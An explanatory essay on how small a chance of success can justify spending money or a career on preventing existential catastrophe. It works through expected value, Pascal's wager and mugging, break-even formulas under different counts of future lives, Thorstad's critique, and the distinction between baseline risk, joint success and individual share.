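# What chance of success justifies working to prevent an existential catastrophe

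## The question and the ideas it needs

Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. The most discussed sources are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence, and some people give large sums or their whole careers to reducing these risks. Their work may make no difference, because the catastrophe might never have come anyway or might happen despite their efforts. The same money or career could go to something with a dependable result, such as preventing malaria.

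So the person has to decide how likely success must be to justify the effort. Proposed thresholds range from about one chance in ten to one in a million, and some people think the stakes are so large that almost any chance is enough. Two people can agree on every fact about the danger and still set different thresholds, because they disagree about how to weigh a small chance of an enormous good against a near-certain smaller one. That question belongs to ethics and to decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain.

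### What counts as an existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. The definition includes the second half because extinction alone is a poor test, as the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Humanity will die out eventually, since the universe will one day be unable to support life, so only premature extinction can count. And from an impartial point of view, it would not be a disaster if *Homo sapiens* slowly evolved into another species with the same intelligence and capacity for feeling.

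Even after those repairs, the test misses cases that seem about as bad, in which human beings survive but most of the value of their future is lost. A nuclear war or a pandemic might leave a small population at subsistence level that never rebuilds an advanced civilisation. A totalitarian regime might use new technology to take permanent control of the world. Extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can feed.

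How much value that is depends partly on ethics. According to totalism, the goodness of a state of affairs is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives, so premature extinction forfeits an immense amount of value. "Person-affecting" views roughly count an outcome as worse only if it is worse for somebody. On these views, it is much less clear that anything is lost when future people never come to exist, though the deaths of everyone now alive would still be a very great harm. Greaves notes that some writers even think early extinction would be a net gain, because of what humans do to other species. People who talk about "the stakes" in this debate usually assume something close to totalism, and a reader who rejects it will want to start with smaller estimates of the value at stake.

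### Odds, probability and expected value

A probability is a number between 0 (impossible) and 1 (certain). Odds express the same information as a ratio between the chance of success and the chance of failure. People usually quote the odds against success, so a hundred-to-one chance means a hundred chances of failure for every one of success, which is a probability of 1 in 101, or about 1%. The extra 1 makes no practical difference for long shots, but it matters when success is more likely, since one-to-one odds are a probability of 1 in 2.

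| Odds against success | Probability | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 1 in 2 | 50% |
| 9 to 1 | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| 100 to 1 | 1 in 101 | about 1% |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | about 1 in a million | about 0.0001% |
| 1,000,000,000 to 1 | about 1 in a billion | about 0.0000001% |

A one-in-a-hundred chance is ten million times as large as a one-in-a-billion chance, but in ordinary speech people use both to mean "not going to happen". Treating them alike causes a lot of confusion in this debate.

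The usual way to combine chances with stakes is expected value. To find the expected value of an action, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Elizabeth Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, use a coin toss: heads, the player receives $10; tails, the player pays $1. Taking the bet has an expected value of (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1) = $4.50. Declining has an expected value of zero. A person who cares only about the money, and values every dollar equally, should take the bet. (Where the numbers measure how much the person values an outcome, and not dollars or lives, the term is expected utility.)

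Hájek and Jackson call this the standard approach to decision theory. It appeals because it considers both how good and how likely an outcome is, and in principle it covers any choice, from carrying an umbrella to buying car insurance. It also works well over the long run. Someone who takes the coin bet a hundred times will end up with about $450. That defence is weaker for existential catastrophe, since nobody can repeat an attempt to save humanity a hundred times. But John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions will choose as if maximising expected utility, even in a gamble that happens only once. Critics of the rule therefore have to say which condition they would give up.

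### Pascal's wager

The rule's oldest famous application, and its most notorious, is an argument for believing in God that the seventeenth-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal left among his unfinished notes. The argument treats belief as a bet and doesn't try to prove that God exists.

Pascal first needed a rule for when a bet is fair, and he took it from the gaming table: what a player stakes for certain should stand to what the player may gain as the chance of winning stands to the chance of losing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* put this into algebra. Call the prize W, the price of playing f and the probability of winning P. A winner comes out ahead by W − f, so the fair price satisfies

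f / (W − f) = P / (1 − P),

which simplifies to f = P × W. The fair price of a bet is its expected value. Read the other way round, P = f / W is the lowest probability at which a given price is worth paying. A stake of 1 for a prize of 100 needs one chance in a hundred; for a prize of a million it needs one in a million. The formula sets no floor under P. A big enough prize will justify any chance above zero.

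In Pascal's wager, a believer gains eternal happiness, which has infinite value, if God exists. If God does not exist, the believer has given up something finite, such as some worldly pleasures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* gives a modern reconstruction in which the expected utility of wagering for God is (p × ∞) + (1 − p) × (some finite amount), where p is the probability that God exists. This sum is infinite for any p above zero, and the expected utility of wagering against God is finite, so wagering for God has the higher expected utility whether p is one half or one in a trillion.

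Philosophers have found many faults in this argument. The best known is that other gods are possible too. Diderot remarked in 1746 that an imam could use the same reasoning equally well, and if several incompatible religions each promise an infinite reward, choosing between them requires some further principle. Another fault remains even if only one god is possible. Suppose someone tosses a coin and wagers for God only on heads. Half of infinity is infinity, so this plan has the same expected utility as outright belief. So does going out for a hamburger, given some small chance of ending up a believer anyway. Once every option has infinite expected utility, maximizing expected utility gives no reason to choose one over another.

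Infinite prizes also violate continuity, one of the consistency conditions behind the theory. Hájek and Jackson illustrate this with a dial that sets the chance of winning salvation rather than nothing. Continuity requires that the gamble be worth exactly one dollar at some setting. No such setting exists when the prize is infinite, because the gamble is worth more than a dollar at every chance above zero and less than a dollar at zero.

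Infinity is only part of the problem with Pascal's wager, so a decision about a finite human future can raise the same problem. Hájek and Jackson point out that the wager has only finitely many readers, so among those who give God's existence any chance at all, there is a smallest probability that anyone assigns. A finite prize large enough to make the wager worth taking for that reader is large enough for all of them.

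### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and the dangers of AI, named the finite version in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). In his original story, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation. 3^^3 is 3 to the 27th power, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents made of that many threes, and 3^^^^3 is far larger.

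The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the threat still matters unless the probability that it is real is extremely small. Yudkowsky was considering a formal version of Occam's razor called Solomonoff induction, in which a hypothesis loses half its probability for each extra bit in the shortest computer program that describes it. Because 3^^^^3 takes very few symbols to write, the number of threatened lives can grow far faster than the probability shrinks. An AI that calculated this way would base its choices on whichever fantastic threat was slightly more probable than its opposite.

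Some readers of the post objected that the mugger might just as well kill the people *because* the victim paid, so the two possibilities cancel. Others replied that people carry out their threats slightly more often than they do the reverse, and that with so many lives at stake, even a slight difference is enough to justify paying. Yudkowsky wrote, "I'd sooner question my grasp of 'rationality' than give five dollars", but admitted that he could not say which principle entitled him to refuse. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), he changed the threat to an offer in which the stranger would save 3^^^^3 people from dying in exchange for five dollars.

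The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the idea into a short dialogue with much smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to bring back ten times that amount the next day. Pascal puts the chance that he will keep such a promise at one in 1,000. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents, but Pascal sensibly replies that a bigger promise is harder to believe, and he doubts the man has 20,000 livres. The mugger then offers happiness instead of money, claiming to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension who can grant any finite quantity of it. Pascal puts the chance that this is true and that the man will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion (a quadrillion is a million billion). The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, which multiplied by Pascal's probability makes 100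 days. The wallet's contents are worth one happy day to Pascal, so his net gain would be nearly 100 days. He sees no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

In the dialogue, Pascal lowers his probability as the promised reward grows while the mugger is offering money, but forgets to do so when the mugger offers magic. If he had kept lowering it in proportion, no offer would have been good enough. But he would have needed a reason to lower it that fast, and merely disliking the conclusion is not one. Hájek and Jackson add that the mugger is not really necessary. Any passer-by might, with some minute probability, repay a gift in the same fantastic way, so a strict maximiser of expected utility should perhaps give their wallet to a stranger. But a stranger might also punish the gift, and once such possibilities get any weight, it is hard to see what the total expected utility would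 be.

### Calling a real project Pascalian

The adjective "Pascalian" comes from these stories and describes an argument that rests on a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous payoff. In practice, the word also implies criticism. The post *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging?* (2025) defines Pascal's mugging as a situation where small probabilities of large value lead to choices that maximise expected utility "but which seem intuitively absurd", and complains that few people have discussed where the threshold should be.

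Many comparisons to Pascal's wager are mistakes, because the speaker has noticed the large payoff and not checked the probability. Yudkowsky objected in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009) that a very large payoff does not by itself make the probability small. The post *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* likewise argues that a 10% chance of human extinction is an ordinary probability, of the sort people reason about all the time. A commenter there replied that critics have a different small probability in mind. They may grant that extinction is fairly likely but doubt that the future would otherwise hold the "septillions" of people who make the payoff astronomical.

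Acting on a small chance is not always absurd, either. Lewis (2023), in *Most\*, small probabilities aren't pascalian*, gives the example of aviation. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Pilots still rehearse engine failures in simulators and plan for one before each take-off, and passengers admire this. The comparison is good but imperfect, because airlines fly millions of flights a year, so the rehearsals very probably save lives across the industry, while a person trying to prevent one catastrophe can't count on such repetition. Lewis's other example, watching for asteroids, is closer. He puts the chance of a planet-killing impact at between one in a million and one in ten million per century, and thinks most people are glad that someone is looking.

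Some of that gladness may come from how little is asked, since a pre-flight briefing takes a few minutes and a career takes decades. But this can't fully explain it, because people refuse Yudkowsky's mugger even though he wants only five dollars. Working on existential risk doesn't protect anyone from the problem either. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), the mugger uses research on existential risk and humanity's long-term potential to exploit a descendant of Pascal who maximises expected utility.

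One answer is that no chance is too small if the stakes are large enough. Philosophers call this view fanaticism, which is a technical term, not an insult. On this view, for any good that someone could have for certain, and any probability above zero, there is some larger good that is better to have at that probability. Someone who holds it could pass up saving 1,000 people for certain in favour of a 1-in-10,000 chance of saving a billion, and would still gamble at worse odds if enough additional lives could be saved. The opposite answer is that some chances are too small to act on whatever the stakes, so a person may keep the wallet, or save the 1,000, when the chance is small enough, however many lives are at stake.

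## How low the odds can go if only expected value counts

Under Pascal's rule for a fair bet, the lowest acceptable chance of winning is the stake divided by the prize. A donor can use the same rule to work out how likely an effort to prevent a catastrophe must be to succeed. The stake is money and the prize is lives, so the donor must first express both in a common unit.

One way to find it is to look at what else the money could do. Suppose a donor can save a life for k dollars through a very good charity. By spending C dollars on preventing a catastrophe, the donor gives up the C / k lives that the charity would have saved. If the effort has a chance P of averting a catastrophe that would otherwise happen, and the catastrophe would cost N lives, the effort saves P × N lives in expectation. The two uses of the money are equally good when P × N = C / k, which rearranges to

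P = C / (k × N).

The donor would have to pay the charity k × N to save as many people, so k × N is the money value of what the effort saves. The break-even chance of success is the value of P that balances the equation. An effort with a better chance than this has a higher expected value than the charity.

P is the fall in the total probability of catastrophe. An effort that cuts the risk from 10% to 9% has a P of 1 in 100, even though it removes a tenth of the risk.

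### Counting only people alive today

The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2021 that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. The philosopher David Thorstad uses that figure as a benchmark in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023). With 8 billion people alive, k × N is $5,000 × 8 billion, or $40 trillion. An effort costing $1 billion therefore breaks even if it has a 1-in-40,000 chance of saving everyone, and an effort costing $1 million breaks even at 1 in 40 million.

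These odds are already very long, even without counting future generations. But the calculation counts all lives equally, even though bed nets mostly save small children, who have more years left than the average person. Counting years of life instead would raise the required chance by perhaps half.

It is harder to say whether any real effort meets the standard. *The case for reducing existential risks*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, includes a guess that $100 billion could cut the risk of extinction over the next century by more than one percentage point. With about 10 billion people alive by mid-century, a one-point cut would save 100 million lives in expectation, at $1,000 each. The charity benchmark at the time was $7,500 per life, so $100 billion would break even if it cut the risk by 1 in 750. If the guess is right, the effort passes easily.

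A more detailed estimate by Greg Lewis, which 80,000 Hours also reports, was about $300,000 a life, and at that price the bed nets save 40 times as many lives per dollar. Lewis assumed an extinction risk of only 1% over the century, which 80,000 Hours thinks is too cautious. Still, the two estimates differ by a factor of 300. Someone who counts only living people has to work out how much risk the money removes before the formula is much use.

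### What a government would pay

Governments value a life at much more than $5,000. American agencies base this value on what people will pay to avoid small risks, for example by looking at the extra wages that dangerous jobs pay. If each of 10,000 people would pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range that starts at about $7 million.

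Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this ordinary method to events that would kill at least 5 billion people. These differ slightly from existential catastrophes, since humanity might recover. They list measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They use published estimates to put the risk of such an event at about 1.85% per decade, and they judge that the measures would lower it by at least 0.1 percentage points, which means at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing a catastrophe.

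Such an event would kill at least five in every nine people, so cutting its probability by 0.1 percentage points saves at least 181,500 of 330 million Americans in expectation. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that all the costs fall at once and all the benefits arrive ten years later, and they discount the benefits by 7% a year, the highest rate that US regulators use. That leaves $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive. The programme still passes a cost-benefit test, and on these cautious inputs it would break even with about a 1 in 1,600 chance of success. With inputs they find more reasonable, including a cut of 0.5 points, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

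This argument relies only on the interests of people alive now, so it is strong even for people who doubt that it matters whether future generations come to exist. But it doesn't show that a donor should pay for the programme. A cut of 0.1 points saves about 5 million people worldwide in expectation, so $400 billion comes to $80,000 a life. That is much less per life than most government safety spending, but sixteen times the cost of saving a life with bed nets. The programme can therefore be a good use of a government's money but a poor use of a philanthropist's, because each would otherwise spend the money on something different.

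### Adding the people who might come later

The break-even odds become far longer once future lives count. The best-known figures come from Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). In the future he called conservative, a billion people live on Earth for another billion years. If each person lives for a century, that makes 10 million billion (10¹⁶) lives. He concluded that lowering existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, is worth at least 100 million lives. Using $5,000 a life in the formula, this future is worth $50 billion billion, so spending $1 billion breaks even at odds of 1 in 50 billion. When he allowed for space settlement and minds running on computers, he argued that even a reduction of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth far more than a billion lives.

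Greaves and MacAskill (2021) develop this argument in more detail in *The case for strong longtermism*. Strong longtermism is the view that the most important feature of what people do today is its effect on the far future. They argue that extinction is an exception to the objection that the effects of any action fade or become unpredictable over thousands of years, because humanity would almost certainly not evolve again. They think survival tends to last too, so an action that determines whether humanity survives this century has effects for as long as humanity would have lasted.

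Greaves and MacAskill then estimate how many people the future could contain. Ten billion lives a century for a million years, roughly the lifespan of a typical mammal species, makes 10¹⁴ lives. Settling the solar system could allow 10²⁷, and filling the Milky Way with digital minds could allow 10⁴⁵. Because these numbers are so far apart, the average depends almost entirely on the largest scenario that a person takes at all seriously. A 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² expected lives, whereas a 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the total. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴. They also try 10¹⁸, and a "restricted" 10¹⁴ that leaves out space settlement and digital minds, for readers who don't want the case to rest on tiny chances of such speculative futures.

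Their results are in lives saved per $100. They take bed nets to save a life for $4,000, which is 0.025 lives per $100.

| Use of the money | If 10¹⁴ lives are to come | If 10¹⁸ | If 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preventing extinction by pandemic | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| Making advanced AI safe | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

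The asteroid row has the firmest numbers. The chance that an asteroid more than 10 kilometres across will hit the Earth in the next century is about 1 in 150 million, and detecting the remaining ones would cost at most $1.2 billion. Greaves and MacAskill assume that an impact would have a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that advance warning would reduce that risk by 5%. For pandemics, they use a 1-in-22,000 risk of extinction this century and assume that $250 billion would reduce it by 1%. They say that their AI figures rest on judgement. They assume that the chance of catastrophe is at least 0.1%, and that $1 billion would prevent it in 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen.

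On the restricted estimate, asteroid detection is far less cost-effective than bed nets, pandemic prevention is roughly equal to them, and only AI, the row with the least evidence behind it, does better. Even AI does better only if future people count. On the AI assumptions, $1 billion buys a 1-in-100,000 chance of success, which saves an expected 80,000 of the people alive today at $12,500 each. That chance is lower than the 1 in 40,000 required if only living people count, but it is 5,000 times the 1 in 500 million required if 10¹⁴ lives count.

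With 10²⁴ lives at stake, the formula no longer rules anything out. A $1 billion effort would break even with a 1 in 5 billion billion chance of success. Shulman and Thornley object that this "overshoots". A government that followed the formula might build underground colonies whose residents stay isolated and train to rebuild civilisation, or pay scientists large salaries to avoid technologies that pose only a slight danger. It would raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care to fund this. They argue that voters would never accept such a policy, and that following ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by nearly as much. That is a good reason for a politician to set the longtermist argument aside, but a private donor doesn't need votes and could reply that the sacrifices are worth making. This leaves open whether anyone should trust expected value at such tiny probabilities.

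### If later centuries are dangerous too

Thorstad disputes the size of the payoff rather than the use of expected value. Bostrom multiplies a small reduction in risk by the number of lives that the Earth could hold over a billion years. But those people will live only if humanity also survives every later danger. If the risk in each century is r, the chance of at least one catastrophe in N centuries is 1 − (1 − r)^N, which approaches certainty as N grows. To have even a 1-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, or ten million centuries, humanity would need a risk below about two in a million per century. Many people who work on the subject put this century's risk at 15 to 20%, roughly a hundred thousand times higher. Thorstad accepts that Bostrom's claim is strictly true, but thinks it misleading to call such a reduction in risk small, or to suppose that people today could bring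 it about.

A simple model, which Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, takes from the philosopher Toby Ord, shows what is left of the prize. Let every century of human life have the same value v and the same extinction risk r. Humanity gets through this century with probability 1 − r, through the next as well with probability (1 − r)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) / r.

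At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Suppose that an effort removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. If humanity survives, it has gained a century worth v and still has the same expected future ahead, worth v(1 − r)/r, for a total of v / r. Multiplying this by the increase in the chance of survival gives f × v. Because r cancels out, halving the risk from 20% to 10% is worth as much as halving it from 2% to 1%. Removing this century's risk altogether is worth one century of human life, however long humanity might have lasted.

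The break-even formula uses the absolute reduction in risk, so the prize in the formula is v / r. The table uses 10 billion lives per century and $5,000 per life, and shows the results beside the earlier ones.

| What counts | Lives at stake | Break-even for $1 billion | Break-even for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 8 billion | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 40 million |
| The future, at 20% risk per century | 50 billion | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 250 million |
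| The future, at 1% risk per century | 1 trillion | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 5 billion |
| The future, at 0.1% risk per century | 10 trillion | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 50 billion |
| A million years on Earth | 10¹⁴ | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 500 billion |
| Bostrom's billion years on Earth | 10¹⁶ | 1 in 50 billion | 1 in 50 trillion |

If the risk stays at 20% per century, counting the entire future makes the acceptable odds only about six times longer than counting living people alone. Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ expected lives fits the same model, with 10 billion lives a century and a steady risk of 1 in 10,000 per century. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how dangerous later centuries will be. Thorstad points out that people who argue that humanity is in great and lasting danger weaken the long-run case for reducing that danger. The case based on people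 alive today is unaffected, because it doesn't depend on what happens after they die.

*High risk, low reward* also tests assumptions that favour reducing risk. If later centuries are better or more populous, so that the hundredth century from now is worth 100² times as much as this one, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth millions of centuries like this one when the risk is 0.02% per century, but fewer than five when it is 20%. Reducing the risk in every future century doesn't add much value either when the risk is high. At 20%, permanently cutting it by a tenth is worth five-ninths of a century, and cutting it by nine-tenths is worth 45 centuries. Permanent cuts are also hard to achieve, because very few institutions founded today could expect to protect anyone in a million years.

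Thorstad applies the point to pandemics, using a published model in which $250 billion removes 1% of the biological risk. The model has three versions with different probabilities of a biological catastrophe, and in the middle one the spending saves life-years for $18 to $50 each. All three omit other threats to humanity's survival. When Thorstad adds a total risk of 20% per century, the cost per life-year rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the spending reduces biological risk only in the present century, the cost is $35,000 to $100,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities. With a total risk of 1%, including the other threats barely changes the original cost, but limiting the benefit to one century raises it to between $1,800 and $5,000. So the objection still has force for people who think the world is fairly safe.

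He also objects that the large estimates multiply the length of the future by the number of people that the Earth or the galaxy could support, though people may not choose to have that many children. Global fertility has fallen from over five children per woman in 1965 to about 2.3, and it is well below replacement in most rich countries. The demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if global fertility settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even if no catastrophe happens. If we count 30 billion future people as well as everyone now alive, spending $1 billion breaks even at a chance of success of about 1 in 190,000.

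That projection assumes that present trends will hold for many centuries, which is a strong assumption. Groups with large families might come to make up more of the population, or technology might make raising children easier. Thorstad answers that fertility is falling in those groups too, and that washing machines and shorter working hours have not reversed the decline. Even if the decline ends, a weaker form of his point holds, because a population can recover and still stay far below what a planet could feed. Digital minds are a harder problem for his argument, since he leaves them out of his projections and grants that a digital population designed to expand might come much closer to the maximum.

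### How much of the prize the replies recover

One reply is that the constant risk in Thorstad's model is an extreme assumption. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a response to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to think humanity either very likely or very unlikely to survive for a billion years. Over that time, or ten million centuries, a steady risk of 0.1% per century gives a chance of survival with more than 4,000 zeros after the decimal point. Hardly anyone has evidence to justify such confidence about the distant future.

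The same response suggests that the annual risk may be much lower than 0.1%. That figure comes from the economist Nicholas Stern, and another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thinks it is at least ten times too high. A risk of 0.1% a year gives humanity about 10 expected centuries, and 0.01% gives about 100. Someone who finds the two estimates equally believable should average these lengths, which gives about 55 centuries. This is equivalent to a constant annual risk of about 0.02%, which is closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's.

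But this reply recovers less than it seems to. If the risk is low in every century, it is also low in this one, so an effort made now can remove little of it. In the simple model, cutting this century's risk by 1% is worth 1% of a century's value whether the world is safe or dangerous, so being unsure which it is changes nothing. The value of the effort grows only if the risk is high now and low later.

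Many people who worry about existential risk think humanity has acquired destructive technology faster than the wisdom to manage it, and will be much safer if it gets through the next few centuries. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. Suppose the risk is 20% in this century and the next, and 1 in 10,000 per century after that. Getting through this century then gives humanity about 8,000 more centuries on average, and spending $1 billion breaks even at a 1 in 400 million chance of success. That is close to the break-even chance if humanity would last a million years on Earth.

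*High risk, low reward* treats this as the best way to defend the astronomical figures, but Thorstad doesn't think the evidence supports it. One difficulty is that thousands of later generations would have to keep the risk tiny. Each would have to make all the sacrifices its own caution required, while nearly all the benefit would go to people not yet born. Thorstad notes that even a few careless generations could undo the work of the rest.

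The hypothesis can matter even to a donor who isn't convinced by it. If a donor gives this safe future only a 1% chance, and otherwise expects a 20% risk in every century, the average prize is still about 85 centuries, and the break-even chance of success for $1 billion falls from 1 in 250,000 to about 1 in 4 million. But more than nine-tenths of that prize comes from a future the donor is 99% sure will not happen.

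## Which chance must be high enough: the danger, the joint effort or one person's share

The break-even formula requires a chance of success, but people who argue about existential risk use three different probabilities, often without saying which they mean. Baseline risk is the probability that the catastrophe happens if nobody makes the effort in question. The chance of joint success is the probability that everyone's combined effort averts a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. The individual share is the probability that one person's work or donation averts a catastrophe that would happen without it.

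These numbers can differ greatly. Suppose that a catastrophe has a 25% chance of happening, and that 10,000 people working together would prevent it in two out of every five cases where it would otherwise happen. The chance that their joint effort prevents a catastrophe is then 10%. If everyone contributes equally, each person's share of that chance is about 1 in 100,000. Someone who insists on at least a one-in-ten chance could accept the job based on the danger or the joint effort, but would refuse it based on their own share.

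### What a high baseline risk leaves out

Before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders and prominent thinkers in the field, the organisers asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent human disempowerment was before 2100. The 59 people who let the organisers publish their answers gave estimates from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Most of them had already decided that existential risk deserved their time, so their estimates are probably biased upward. One critic added that the invitations favoured people with a particular set of views. Another commenter compared the results with an earlier forecasting tournament, in which the middle 90% of estimates for extinction caused by AI this century ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

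The organisers asked what will happen, so the 25% already allows for the safety work that respondents expect other people to do. The baseline risk, without that work, might be higher. But some respondents thought that humanity could lose control of its future without losing most of that future's value, so their estimates for existential catastrophe might be lower. The figure doesn't show whether anyone can change the outcome. Someone might answer 25% because they think nobody is trying hard enough, or because they think nothing anyone tries will help.

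When someone calls work on AI safety Pascalian, people still cite figures like these to argue that the danger is far too likely for the word to apply, as the post *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* did. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, argues that this answer fails. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) He imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads, or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for a passer-by's wallet. The passer-by puts the chance that the stranger can do this at 1 in a "bajillion", but the stranger points out that the coin will settle the fate of 10 bajillion people. When the passer-by objects that this sounds like Pascal's mugging, the stranger replies that it can't be, because the chance of everyone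 going to hell is 50%.

Thornley expects nobody to hand over the wallet for that reason. Handing it over makes a difference only if the stranger is telling the truth and the coin would otherwise have landed tails, and the chance of that is 1 in 2 bajillion. It still saves five people in expectation, which is why the case resembles the older muggings. The high baseline risk doesn't make the offer more reasonable. So a person defending work on AI safety has to show that they have a good enough chance of averting the catastrophe, which a high chance of catastrophe doesn't show.

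Thornley thinks the chance is good enough. He argues that the outcome is still wide open, and that his readers are at most about four introductions away from presidents and the heads of AI companies, so they can influence the people in charge through a few intermediaries. He concludes that their chances are far better than 1 in a bajillion. A commenter asked what number he would give, considering how many other people are trying to affect the same outcome, and how large it must be to justify a whole career rather than a small precaution like wearing a seat belt.

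Thornley's post gives no figure, and it is hard to get one from his argument. A chance of 1 in a billion is also far better than 1 in a bajillion, and a chain of four acquaintances may carry no influence. Another commenter noted that the wallet can only help or do nothing, whereas safety work might make a catastrophe more likely. People in the field think some respected projects do this, though they disagree about which ones. Thornley agreed that a person should count this possibility. Someone with a 3-in-a-million chance of averting a catastrophe and a 2-in-a-million chance of causing one lowers the risk by only 1 in a million.

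His criticism also depends on who is deciding. One reader replied that people who cite a high baseline risk are usually discussing what governments should do, and assume that a determined government could reduce the risk a great deal. Thornley was willing to assume this about governments, but thought it far too doubtful to assume about an individual. Unlike a donor with $100, a government considering a $400 billion programme like the one Shulman and Thornley costed can decide whether the whole programme goes ahead, so its own share is the programme's full chance of success.

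### A tiny part of a large effort

Yudkowsky proposed a different test in 2013, during an argument about donations to his organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He pointed out that in any large effort that either succeeds or fails, each extra dollar can add only a tiny amount to the chance of success. He saw nothing wrong with this. In his view, an argument is Pascalian only if the whole route to safety has a tiny chance of working and someone uses the size of the payoff to cut off discussion of where the next unit of effort should go. (He sets demanding minimum odds for his own work, but he applies them to whole projects too.)

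A joint $1 billion effort with a 10% chance of success illustrates his point. If every dollar contributes equally, a $100 donation provides a ten-millionth of that chance, or 1 in 100 million. If only the individual share matters, that is too small to justify donating. But if ten million donors each keep their $100 for this reason, together they give up a 10% chance of saving everyone.

The break-even formula gives the same result however the donors divide the money. If only people alive today count, $1 billion breaks even at a 1 in 40,000 chance of success, and the joint effort's 10% chance is 4,000 times better. A $100 donation breaks even at 1 in 400 billion, and its 1 in 100 million chance is also 4,000 times better. A person who goes by expected value alone therefore doesn't have to choose between Thornley's test and Yudkowsky's. The choice matters to people who also require a minimum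 chance of success, because they have to decide which probability the minimum applies to.

Assuming that all contributions have an equal effect is a simplification. The first few million dollars may pay for the most important work and the last few million may add very little, so the average share can be a poor guide to the effect of the next donation. Yudkowsky accepted that a donor choosing between two efforts that both need money should estimate the effect of an extra dollar. He denied only that a small estimate makes either effort Pascalian.

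The same discussion shows how easily people confuse these probabilities. In a recorded talk, a speaker had multiplied an 80% chance that advanced AI eventually arrives, an 80% chance that it kills everyone without safeguards, a 40% chance that people manage to create the safeguards, and a 30% chance that current work is the reason they manage it. The result is between 7% and 8%. A critic replied that a donor could use this number only if they were 30% confident that humanity would survive with their chosen organisation's work and die without it. The critic was right that the donor needs a different number, because the speaker had estimated the chance that all current work jointly succeeds. One organisation's chance is smaller unless it does nearly all of that work, and one donation's share is smaller still.

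Thornley's coin story can't show whether a minimum should apply to the joint chance or to the individual share, because the stranger wants only one wallet and so both probabilities are the same tiny number. A reader of his post separated them by imagining a bajillion small sacrifices, each adding one part in a bajillion to the chance of a good outcome, so that together they make it certain. Anyone who refuses each sacrifice as Pascalian will refuse them all, and everyone will go to hell, even though making them all would have been well worth it.

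### The chance that one vote decides an election

Voting in a large election has this structure too. A serious candidate's supporters have a good chance of winning together, but a single vote almost never decides the result. *What Is the Probability Your Vote Will Make a Difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin 2012) estimates the chance that one vote would decide the 2008 American presidential election. For each state, it multiplies the chance that a candidate would need that state to win by the chance that its vote would then be an exact tie. Gelman (2008) published the results under the same title a week before polling day. The average across the country was 1 in 60 million, but in four states (Colorado, New Hampshire, New Mexico and Virginia) a vote had about a 1-in-10-million chance of being decisive. *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred* also gives about 1 in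 10 million for close national elections such as the one in 1992, varying roughly tenfold among states.

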